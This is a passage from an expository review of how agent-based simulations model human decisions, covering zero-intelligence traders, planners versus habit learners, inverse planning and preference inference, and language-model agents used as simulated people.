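The random traders are much worse at reproducing prices. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, measured how widely prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for simulated traders that planned one step ahead. These planners used past bids and asks to estimate the chance that an offer would be accepted, then chose the offer with the highest expected gain. A modeller could therefore use random traders to find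 out whether goods reach the people who value them most, but not to forecast prices or which traders make money.

Gjerstad and Shachat also object to Gode and Sunder's description of the limits on prices as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A market can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but not from paying more than a unit is worth to them, because only the buyer knows that value. Refusing to trade at a loss is part of how the traders decide, and without it the simulated markets were not efficient. The objection is sound, but refusing losses is still far less demanding than maximising profit.

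The result also depends on a rule that Gode and Sunder mentioned only as a simplification. After every trade, their market cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so the remaining traders had to name new prices. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008) ran 500 simulations of a similar market with 200 random traders. Average efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50% without it, when each trader had only one chance to name a price. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, letting traders learn greatly increases efficiency without the rule and slightly reduces it with the rule. Whether the decision model matters can therefore depend on a market rule that a modeller might not think to report.

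### The same end by different paths

In *Modelling Agent Decision Making in Agent-based Simulation*, Klügl and Nordås (2023) changed only how the firms in a simulated economy made decisions. In each round, 200 manufacturers chose between hiring consulting engineers and licensing software that automates the engineers' work, and 60 engineering firms chose which of the two to sell. Software became cheaper to adopt as more manufacturers used it.

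In one version, firms chose the option with the higher estimated profit. In the other, they learned from past profits using the same rule as the habit learner described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.5. These firms chose mostly at random at first and experimented less over time.

In both versions, nearly every firm ended up using or selling software. This took about 50 rounds when firms looked ahead and about 1,000 when they learned from experience. A round can represent a year only in the forward-looking version, because no real company would give up its consulting business just to see what happened. The learning version therefore can't be used to forecast how many years adoption will take, or to conclude that real firms would take twenty times as long if they learned from experience.

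Forward-looking engineering firms often overestimated their share of the software market, lost money and went back to consulting, so the number selling software rose and fell sharply. The learners made no forecasts, and the number of them selling software changed more smoothly.

Klügl and Nordås generalise too far when they conclude that the results don't depend on how the agents decide, as they partly recognise by calling their model "rather benign". In the model, each new user makes the software more attractive to the next, which pushes forward-looking and learning firms towards the same result. Even so, the forward-looking version was highly sensitive to how large a market share firms thought they might win. With some settings, engineering firms never risked switching. The learning version worked only when there were enough firms.

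Congestion can also lead drivers who choose routes in different ways to the same result. Suppose 1,000 drivers share two roads. The old one takes 20 minutes plus a minute for every 50 drivers on it, and the new one takes 14 minutes plus a minute for every 50. Both take 27 minutes when 350 drivers use the old road and 650 use the new one. If a few drivers a day move to whichever road was faster, traffic settles near this split, whether those drivers compared the routes or copied a neighbour.

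But suppose all 1,000 drivers took the old road yesterday, the trip took 40 minutes, and each driver now plans as if nobody else will switch. They all take the new road, which then takes 34 minutes, while the empty old road would have taken 20. The next day they all go back to the old road. In this simulation, the number of drivers who respond at once affects the results more than whether they plan.

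### One theory, three programs

A modeller who replaces the planner with a psychological theory still has to turn the theory into code. In *One Theory*, Muelder and Filatova (2018) tested how much this step matters, using the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen proposed in 1991. In this theory, people's intention to act depends on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have over it.

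Muelder and Filatova simulated 5,800 households in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen deciding every six months for 15 years whether to install solar panels. They wrote one version of the theory themselves and adapted two from earlier models. All three versions used the same data, and in each, households considered how soon the panels would pay for themselves, how much carbon they would save, how many neighbours had them, and comfort.

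| Version | How affordability enters | When a household installs panels | Final uptake |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Muelder and Filatova's own | A partly random check that comes first | If panels have higher utility than no panels | 91% |
| Adapted from Schwarz and Ernst | As one part of the utility | If panels have higher utility than no panels | 75% |
| Adapted from Rai and Robinson | A check that compares income with the payback | If the utility of panels passes a fixed threshold | 58% |

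Uptake levelled off within a few years in the second and third versions, but kept growing for about 14 years in the first.

The choice of version also changed the policy implications. Muelder and Filatova let just over half the households misjudge how soon the panels would pay for themselves. Final uptake hardly changed in the first version, rose from 75% to 77% in the second, and rose from 58% to 98% in the third. A council using the third version would conclude that accurate information discourages households from installing panels, while one using either of the others would expect an information campaign to make little difference.

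The jump probably occurs because households in the third version make a new error every six months that affects whether they pass the affordability check. A household with a 10% chance of a favourable error on each attempt has a 96% chance of making at least one over 30 attempts. Few modellers would notice this if they knew only that their agents follow the theory of planned behaviour.

Muelder and Filatova's study shows only how far the versions can diverge, because they did not set out to test which one was correct. All three versions add up utilities, so the study does not compare planners with other kinds of agents. A modeller who compares a planner with the theory of planned behaviour is comparing it with only one implementation of that theory. *Formalizing the Theory of Planned Behavior in Agent-Based Models, Literature review* (2024) found that researchers still turn the theory into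 code in different ways.

### Small groups and whole organisations

The level at which a modeller wants accurate predictions matters too. *Design Versus Cognition* (Carley, Prietula and Lin, 1998) compared people with four kinds of simulated agent on a task in which a group classifies an aircraft as friendly, neutral or hostile. An aircraft has nine characteristics, each scored from 1 to 3. It is friendly if the scores add up to less than 17, hostile if they total more than 19, and neutral otherwise. Nobody in the group knows this rule. Nine analysts each see three of the characteristics and make a recommendation, and then either the majority or a manager decides.

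Carley and colleagues also varied whether analysts worked in threes with identical information or each saw a different combination. Every group classified the same 30 aircraft. The table gives the percentage they got right:

| Who makes the decisions | Vote, shared information | Vote, different information | Manager, shared information | Manager, different information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agents that pick what was most often right before | 88% | 85% | 45% | 50% |
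| Agents that guess in proportion to past results | 78% | 72% | 40% | 37% |
| Agents that follow a fixed procedure | 82% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Agents built on Soar, a detailed model of thinking | 73% | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| People | 50% | 57% | 47% | 55% |

People did best when they voted and each analyst had different information. Three of the four kinds of agent did not show this pattern, and the fourth, which followed a fixed procedure, did as well with a manager as with voting. Someone who used the Soar agents to choose a design would have given every analyst the same information, which made people less accurate. None of the agents reliably predicted which aircraft people would get wrong.

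The researchers then simulated 69 real organisations that had faced a crisis, such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. They matched each simulation to the organisation's structure, training and main difficulty, and rated performance from 1 (low) to 3 (high). In both the real and the simulated data, hierarchies whose staff relied on experience averaged 2.35, while those whose staff followed standard procedures averaged 1.41.

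Carley and colleagues conclude that simple agents can predict how a whole organisation performs, while small groups and individuals need more detailed ones. The matching averages are weaker evidence for the claim about whole organisations than they appear. The researchers ranked the simulated organisations, then labelled 28 as low, 31 as moderate and 10 as high to match the numbers among the real ones. This guaranteed that the overall averages would match, but not the differences between types of organisation. Only five of the 69 organisations were teams, and the average for teams that relied on experience came from just one.

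The choice among simple agents also mattered. In the crises, organisations that followed procedures did worse than those that relied on experience, so a modeller who gave every organisation the same kind of agent would have missed the difference. Carley and colleagues say only that simple models "may be" accurate for whole organisations, and that nobody knows whether a perfect model of individuals would predict organisations better.

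### What planning costs in a large population

Even if planners fit people better, a modeller may not be able to run enough of them. In *To Plan or Not to Plan* (2017), Bogdanovych and Trescak simulated everyday life in Mesopotamia around 5000 BC, with fishers, bakers, potters and shepherds who had to eat, rest and trade. Using a simple two-dimensional version, they counted how many agents a laptop could run at 30 frames a second, a common minimum for smooth video.

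With a method based on the game *The Sims*, the laptop ran more than 4,000 agents. Each agent compared the available objects and used the one that would improve its mood most. The object then supplied the steps to follow. With planning, the laptop ran only 105 agents. A hungry potter, for example, had to search backwards from having food, which required a trade, which required a pot, which required clay, which required water.

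When agents could reuse a plan that an earlier agent with the same role, goal and situation had found, the laptop ran 770 of them. Faster computers have made the absolute numbers out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The agents based on *The Sims* also maximise a kind of utility, so it is the search for a sequence of actions that takes up the computing time, and reusing plans avoids much of that search.

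Bogdanovych and Trescak still recommend planning for research simulations that don't need to run in real time. They found the planners more believable, better at coordinating with one another, and easier to extend with new objects. They didn't compare either kind of agent with records of human behaviour, so their recommendation is a judgement about design and appearance.

### How to choose a decision model

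Wijermans, Scholz and colleagues (2023) say in *Agent decision-making* that modellers seldom explain why their decision model suits the situation they are simulating. They want authors to give reasons and reviewers to ask for them, though they don't expect anyone to prove a model is the best. In their survey of 117 modellers, half said their agents made decisions differently depending on the situation, but only 18% had agents that could change their own rules. Their guiding questions include whether people decide deliberately, how far ahead they look, and whether they can correct a mistake later.

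Together with the comparisons above, these suggest five questions for a modeller to answer in order:

1. Is the situation familiar to the people in it? If they have repeated an action for years in stable conditions, a routine is cheap to simulate and will often match a planner's choices. People facing something new have no routine to repeat. A planner with short foresight is a reasonable first guess, since it fitted beginners at unfamiliar board games better than an expert model did.

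2. Does the simulated policy change the situation? A rule fitted to past behaviour may be enough if the policy leaves people's options, costs and cues alone. If the policy is a toll, the agents need some way to trade money against time and some way to find out about the toll.

3. Do people have enough at stake, and enough time, to deliberate? A household can spend months deciding on solar panels, while a driver has seconds to choose a lane. High stakes are not sufficient without time or a second option in mind, as the fire commanders showed. If some people deliberate and others don't, an agent that switches between the two, such as the Consumat, may suit better than either alone.

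4. Is the target an individual or an aggregate? For an aggregate, the modeller can replace the agents with much cruder ones and see whether the result changes. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the use of random traders for this purpose, to separate the effects of a market's rules from those of its traders' behaviour. The test has to use the quantity of interest, since random traders reproduced efficiency but not prices. Predictions about individuals, small groups or the speed of a change usually need more realistic agents.

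5. Do the data separate the candidate models? Traffic counts from before the bridge opened can't distinguish the planning commuter from the habit learner, but a count on the first morning after the news could. If no such data exist, the modeller can run the simulation with each candidate and publish the range. For solar panels in Dalfsen, that would have meant forecasting an uptake of 58% to 91%, even before allowing for households that misjudge the payback.

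## What goes wrong when people's goals are inferred by assuming that they plan?

Researchers can also run a planning model backwards to infer people's goals from their actions, which is called *inverse planning*. In machine learning, much the same method is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Researchers usually want to know people's goals because goals carry over to new situations. For example, if they know that a commuter wants to save time, they can suggest a route in another town, which they couldn't do if they knew only which road the commuter takes.

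The method uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\times P(\text{goal})$$

The observer starts with a *prior* for each candidate goal, which is how likely they thought that goal was before seeing any actions. They multiply it by the probability, taken from the planning model, that a planner with that goal would have acted as the person did, and then compare the results across goals. If the person wasn't planning, the model gives the wrong probability for their actions, and the observer can end up confident of a goal the person never had.

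### Twenty mornings on the old road

Suppose the commuter has taken the old road on all 20 working mornings since the bridge opened. The old road takes 30 minutes and the new route 24, and α is still 0.5 per minute. An observer considers three explanations:

| Explanation | Chance of the old road on one morning | Chance of the old road on all 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plans, and cares only about time | 0.047 | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |
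| Plans, and likes the old road as much as saving 10 minutes | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Cares only about time, but acts from habit | 0.9994 | 0.989 |

An observer who assumes planning can consider only the first two explanations, and finds the liking about 10²⁵ times as likely as the other if the priors are equal. Even if the observer had initially thought the liking a million times less likely, they would now be practically certain of it. An observer who also considers habit, represented by the learner whose stored values are still −30 and −45, finds habit about 12 times as likely as the liking.

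If a navigation app makes this mistake and infers that the commuter likes the old road, it will keep recommending that road, and the commuter, who wants to save time, will lose 6 minutes a day.

Adding habit to the list isn't enough, though, because the factor of 12 depends on the liking being worth 10 minutes. If it is worth 21 minutes, the old road is effectively 15 minutes better, and the chance of taking it is again 0.9994. The chance is the same for a planner who never heard about the bridge and still believes that the alternative takes 45 minutes. The observer can't distinguish these three explanations using the 20 mornings alone, and has to rely on the priors or find other evidence.

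Closing the old road for ten mornings would help the observer distinguish a liking for that road from habit or ignorance of the bridge. Once it reopened, the habit learner would take the bridge on about 87% of mornings and the planner who hadn't heard of the bridge before on 95%, while the commuter with the 21-minute liking for the old road would nearly always go back to it. To distinguish habit from ignorance, the observer could instead tell the commuter about the bridge and see which route they take the next day.

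### How do people explain the same commuter?

Inverse planning began partly as a theory of how people understand one another, and *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that such models can closely match the beliefs, preferences and even habits that observers infer. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether observers consider habit in a case much like the commuter's. They showed 264 people a map on which someone repeatedly took the shortest route from work to home, and then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen the person take the old route twice, 94% expected the person to take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen it eight times.

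The person stayed on the old route. When asked why, 43% of the first group and 57% of the second used words such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot". So observers often use habit to explain a surprise, but seldom predict that someone will act from habit. In another experiment, the number of days someone had driven the old route did not reliably affect predictions unless the question mentioned habit. When it did, the predicted chance of staying on the old route rose with repetition but levelled off at about half, even after 100 days.

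In another scenario, observers thought of habit more readily. Gershman and colleagues described a man who had just been warned that his office door would jam if he turned the knob anticlockwise, but did so anyway. If his doors at home opened that way, 32 of 41 people put it down to habit, and only one thought he wanted to trap his colleague inside. Gershman and colleagues weren't sure why habit came to mind more readily here than on the map. Opening a door is more routine and takes less time than finding a route, but they didn't test either explanation.

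Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute too many actions to planning. They cite a study in which most people who had walked a virtual maze nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. But they didn't measure how real commuters behave in the situation they described, so they can't say how large the error is.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even if someone plans perfectly, more than one goal can explain their actions. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2004 result that a learner can imitate an expert without identifying the expert's reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every utility leaves a perfect planner's choices unchanged. Observing the planner in many different environments can remove most of the remaining ambiguity.

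Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity, which arises when the observer doesn't know how well the person plans. They use "planner" for anything that turns a goal into behaviour, however badly. If R is the goal, p the planner and π the person's policy, the pair fits whenever

$$p(R)=\pi$$

They give the observer every advantage by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Any goal whatever still fits, because there is always some planner that turns it into that behaviour. Three of the pairs that fit are absurd:

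| What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Does the same things whatever the goal |
| To do exactly what they do | Always takes the best next action |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | Always takes the worst next action |

The first is like a pure habit, and the second is the empty utility function that fits any record of behaviour. A variant of the third is more troubling. It reverses the goal in the most sensible account of someone and assumes that they get every choice backwards. The commuter then wants a slow drive and keeps failing to get one. This variant predicts the same actions as the sensible account in every situation, including after the old road closes. The closure test above worked only because the observer had already excluded such explanations.

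When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and goal by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the goal produces the person's whole policy, so the program for a pair that fits can't be much shorter than one for the policy alone. The three absurd pairs add only a few lines to the policy, which makes them about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the goal also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goal from its opposite.

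Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages that can express the extra steps briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible account is less simple than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price someone would pay for wine and for chocolate. This is plausible, but the main result doesn't depend on it, because we can't use simplicity to choose between the accounts if they are equally simple.

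### What can extra assumptions do?

Nobody seriously thinks that commuters want slow drives. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the behaviour is equally consistent with this explanation, so observers must use assumptions of their own to rule it out. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as acting reasonably. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share many of these assumptions.

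The softmax rule is one such assumption. It makes better options more likely, so it excludes anyone who gets every choice backwards. It also treats every departure from the best option as random, which is why the observer attributed a liking to the commuter. A weaker assumption might be that people choose roughly what they want when the choice is easy and they know the facts. An observer could then learn the commuter's tastes from a trip in an unfamiliar town where both travel times are displayed, and use those tastes to interpret the drive to work.

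Evidence about how people reach a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and pays to see his cards. She has an excellent hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is better. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and have concluded from his manner that she will. These opposite goals lead to the same move, but someone who could see which information Alice used would know which goal she had. Reading the code could reveal this for a computer program, but for a person one would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and that takes further assumptions.

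These assumptions are open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. So what an observer concludes about someone's goals will depend partly on whose idea of a mistake the observer adopts.

### Temptation and ignorance

The most direct fix is to build specific human failings into the planning model. Evans and colleagues, who give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit, allow for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a benefit d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 10. When the doughnut is three steps away and the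 café is five, the doughnut counts for 1.5 and the café for 1.67, so the person sets out for the café. Outside the doughnut shop, with the café still two steps away, the doughnut counts for 6 and the café for 3.3, so the person chooses the doughnut.

Someone who doesn't foresee being tempted walks past the doughnut shop and gives in, while someone who does may take a longer route to avoid it. An observer can learn a good deal from that detour. Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of tastes, beliefs and discounting. In one test, a simulated person chose the doughnut shop on two outings and took the long way round to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as random error.

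Of 50 people who judged the same three outings, 54% also thought that the person preferred the café. The margin of error is 7 points, so the true share may not be a majority. The comparison tests agreement with observers, and the shortcut experiments suggest that observers may make mistakes too. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to this standard as a priority.

Their method allows for a commuter who doesn't know that the bridge is open, so it could explain the 20 mornings without inventing a liking for the old route. But it doesn't allow for a commuter who knows about the bridge, wants to save time and still turns off at the old junction.

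### Plans that fail

People's failed attempts also reveal their goals. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a planner that searches for a while, carries out the partial plan it has found and then plans again. The length of each search is random. In one maze puzzle, an agent wants one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. A short-sighted agent may use its key on the first door and then find a second door behind it, with no other key within reach.

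A human observer sees at once which gem the agent wanted. The standard model assumes that the agent plans the whole route in advance, so it has trouble explaining why an agent would lock itself out of the gem it wanted. In a pilot study with eight people and ten such mazes, the short-sighted planner's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard model's.

The method is also much faster, because the observer needs to extend each imagined plan only as far as the person has got. In the gem puzzle it needed about 3 seconds of preparation, while a standard method took 55 minutes and did no better than guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly tested its accuracy on simulated agents, but they also recorded five people solving the puzzles. Three-quarters of the way through, the goal the method ranked most likely was correct in 79% of the gem puzzles, where guessing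 would be right a third of the time. In a second puzzle, where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it was correct in 73%.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also models slips of the hand and muddled goals. When an agent stacks blocks to spell "paer", people conclude that it wants "pear", but the standard model favours "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 on the gem task and 0.86 on the word task. However, simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were slips, and the standard model worked well for planning errors that the agent corrected within a move or two.

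In both studies, the observer also starts with a short list of possible goals that includes the right one. Someone watching a stranger in the street isn't given such a list.

### How long did the person think?

Another weakness of softmax is that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse the other options are, not on how hard the best one is to find. Suppose someone chooses a distant exit from a maze when the route to it is obvious, and a nearer exit when it is not. If the route to the distant exit is equally long in both cases, a softmax model cannot explain the difference. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead infer both what the person wanted and how long the person computed. A 20-step search also produces the answers it would have given after 1, 2 or 10 steps, so an observer can compare all of these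 by running only the longest search.

Jacob and colleagues' method, which infers a limited search, predicted 44% of moves in simulated mazes, against 20% for softmax. This isn't surprising, because they had generated the moves with the same kind of search. Human chess is a harder test, and there the method predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for an existing model of search and 42.06% for imitation without search. The method made little difference on a task in which people described colours to a partner.

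The estimated thinking times are more interesting than the small gain in accuracy. They rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as one would expect if they measure something real. The chess test is less informative about inferring goals, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that all the players were trying to win.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

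*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models each person as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. The data come from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function and several planners that share it, each counting rewards over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 and 10 for the pedestrians). Another component then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

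The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes it had not learned from:

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard, with unlimited foresight | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed length of foresight | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, with no goals | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Limiting the planning models' foresight accounted for most of the improvement in predicting how people cross the road, and varying it accounted for most of the improvement in predicting how they overtake. But plain imitation, which copies what people did in similar situations, predicted better than any of the planning models. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time to a collision did as well as imitation. Forecasting these drivers therefore doesn't require inferring their goals.

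The new method also changed the inferred goals less than it changed the predictions. Its rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 on average for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, and two runs of the same method correlated only about as well. The better predictions therefore don't show that the new method came closer to people's actual goals, and Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of those goals.

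The estimates of drivers' foresight are also tentative. Drivers who described themselves as more impulsive changed their foresight more when a car was close ahead, but the estimated size of that change was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

### Can an observer do without a planner?

All five repairs still assume that people plan, but change what the planner knows, how long it searches or how far ahead it looks. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robotics paper about inferring what a demonstrator intends from a few examples, also treats the demonstrator as a planner with limits. None of these methods includes the habitual commuter among its candidates, although Bayes' rule allows it. Including the habitual commuter would add only one row to the table of 20 mornings, but the researcher would have to specify how habits form and how strong they get, and the laboratory evidence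 on both is unsettled.

Other researchers use supervised learning instead of a planner. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a growing body of work in robotics that learns rewards this way, and its own method makes no assumption about how people's behaviour is produced. In principle, such a program could learn that people who stay on an old road after a bridge opens often want to save time. But someone would first have to find out what the people in the examples wanted, by asking them or by some other means, and decide whether to believe the answer.

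## Do agents built on language models act more like people?

A language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous amount of writing, much of it about what people do. A modeller can therefore prompt it for a simulated person's next action without writing down a utility function or a list of rules.

### How the agent chooses an action

Concordia, a software library that Vezhnevets and colleagues released in 2023, shows how such an agent works. Each agent has a long-term memory, a list of sentences about who the person is and what has happened to them. Before the agent acts, several components search this memory and use the language model to write short summaries, for example of where the person is or what they can afford. The program combines the summaries into a prompt about what this person would do next, and the model generates a reply in ordinary English, such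 as "Alex makes breakfast". A separate program called the Game Master determines what happens as a result, keeps track of quantities such as money, and sends each agent a description of what it can observe.

In symbols, the agent draws its action from

$$a_t\sim p(\cdot\mid f(z_t))$$

Here z is the set of summaries at time t, f arranges them into a prompt, and p is the probability the model assigns to each continuation. Concordia and softmax planners both choose actions at random, but a softmax planner's probabilities rise with expected utility, while Concordia's depend on how likely the action is as the next line of the text.

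Suppose the commuter's memory contains the sentences "She drives to work by the old road" and "The news said the new bridge cuts the other route to 24 minutes". If the memory search finds both, the model may well write that she tries the bridge. If the search finds only the first, she takes the old road. The modeller never specifies how much she values each minute saved.

Vezhnevets and colleagues say their agents have "no utility function under the hood". The language model only predicts how the text in working memory continues, so the agents don't imagine several futures and pick the best one.

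### Has the planner disappeared?

Many agents built on language models have planning added back as text. A Concordia agent can have a component for its goal and another that rewrites its plan when the old one becomes unworkable. The simulated villagers in *Generative Agents* (2023), whose memory design Concordia adopted, had long-term plans, and the researchers tested them by asking, for example, what they would be doing at 10 the next morning. The agents in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) have a planning module that can reason step by step or follow the belief-desire-intention scheme. If people don't plan most of their day, an agent that starts the day by writing a schedule is a doubtful model of how they act.

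Modellers can also still adjust the result through the prompt. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that their agents may look rational if the prompt tells them to simulate economists, and that language models are often sensitive to exact wording. They recommend running a simulation with many wordings, for much the same reason that a modeller would vary a satisficer's threshold.

It is also unclear how far a written plan controls what the agent does. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden's team had used with people. Fourteen models showed their full reasoning, which the researchers turned into a tree of the moves and replies each model had considered. On average, a model's longest line of play was between 1 and 3.5 moves,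 compared with the 4 to 6 that van Opheusden's team had inferred from people's choices.

The models hardly used even this much foresight. For every model the researchers could fit, a formula that scored only the position after the first move predicted its choices better than one that used the whole tree. The researchers then deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice 32%, 39% and 60% of the time. When the researchers restored only the passages about that move and its immediate consequences, the rates fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis lowered them by at most about two more percentage points.

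The models therefore wrote out long plans but chose their moves by looking one step ahead, much as people do in a game they have never played. The evidence comes from a single board game, but a modeller shouldn't assume that a simulated person's schedule explains what that person does next.

### A thousand interviewed people

The best evidence that language models can stand in for particular people comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the current version of the study, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 information about each person, withholding the answers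 it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same guess for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
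| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The first version of the study became known for its 85% score. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), this meant that the agents matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. In the current version, the agents score 92% on the same measure, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

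The games are a better test of action because people had money at stake, and the interviews didn't improve predictions in them. The simulated people's choices were too close to the ones that would earn them the most, and this bias was as strong with interviews as with demographic details alone. The smaller model had a lower error, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they act when incentives change. An interview with the commuter might therefore help predict what she thinks of public transport, but not whether she will cross a new bridge.

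The simulated people also took part in five psychology experiments. The simulation based on interviews and surveys predicted well which experiments would have larger effects (a correlation of 0.92), but it typically made the effects about five times too large. A council using such agents to forecast the response to a toll could get the direction right but badly overestimate how many drivers would change route. None of these tests involved an everyday action that people repeat in the same place.

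### A model trained on experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, further trained an existing language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than established psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

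Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well but dispute what this shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same method could fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers must compare mechanisms as well as results before calling a system human-like.

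Friedman judged theories by their predictions, so he would not have objected. For a simulation of everyday life, a bigger concern is that the choices came from experiments. Participants usually know that they are making a choice, and experimenters have found it hard to create habits in the laboratory. A model trained on such records may have had few habits to learn from.

### Are language models too rational?

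In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus, and found that the models overestimated how rational people are. The tasks included choosing between risky options and inferring what someone prefers, according to *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026). Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the problem has not disappeared.

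*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. The study varied the order of the gambles, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the chooser had to give a reason. The choices of reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always takes the highest expected payoff, compared with only 0.14 for people's choices. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning brings a model's choices closer to that agent's.

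Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were less rational but not much more like people. Among widely used models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was closest to people, with a correlation of 0.42. Changing the order of the gambles or describing them as losses affected the conversational models more than it affected people, so the models made mistakes that people mostly avoid. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which resemble classic cases where people don't choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, so the gap between models and people would probably be smaller for ordinary choices.

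The evidence from games between several players is more mixed. In the *beauty contest*, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, someone who expects others to reason that way should pick 22, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a comparison in which people picked about 37 on average and leading models about 18.

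Teo's own experiments used a public goods game with ten rounds. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each, and every token a player puts in a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Each contribution therefore increases the group's total but leaves the contributor with less. People typically start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the rounds go by. Models from the older Qwen 2.5 family, in six sizes, kept their contributions level or raised them, and they didn't contribute less in the last round even when the instructions identified it. But Teo also cites a survey of 25 models, which found that they stopped cooperating in the final round.

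Teo proposes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) that language models retrieve the textbook solution to a familiar game, while people depart from it because they can't do the full calculation. This explanation fits the beauty contest, but one of the 15 studies in Teo's table contradicts it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is not to cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. "Too rational" describes recent reasoning models fairly well, but not language models in general.

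### Individuals and crowds

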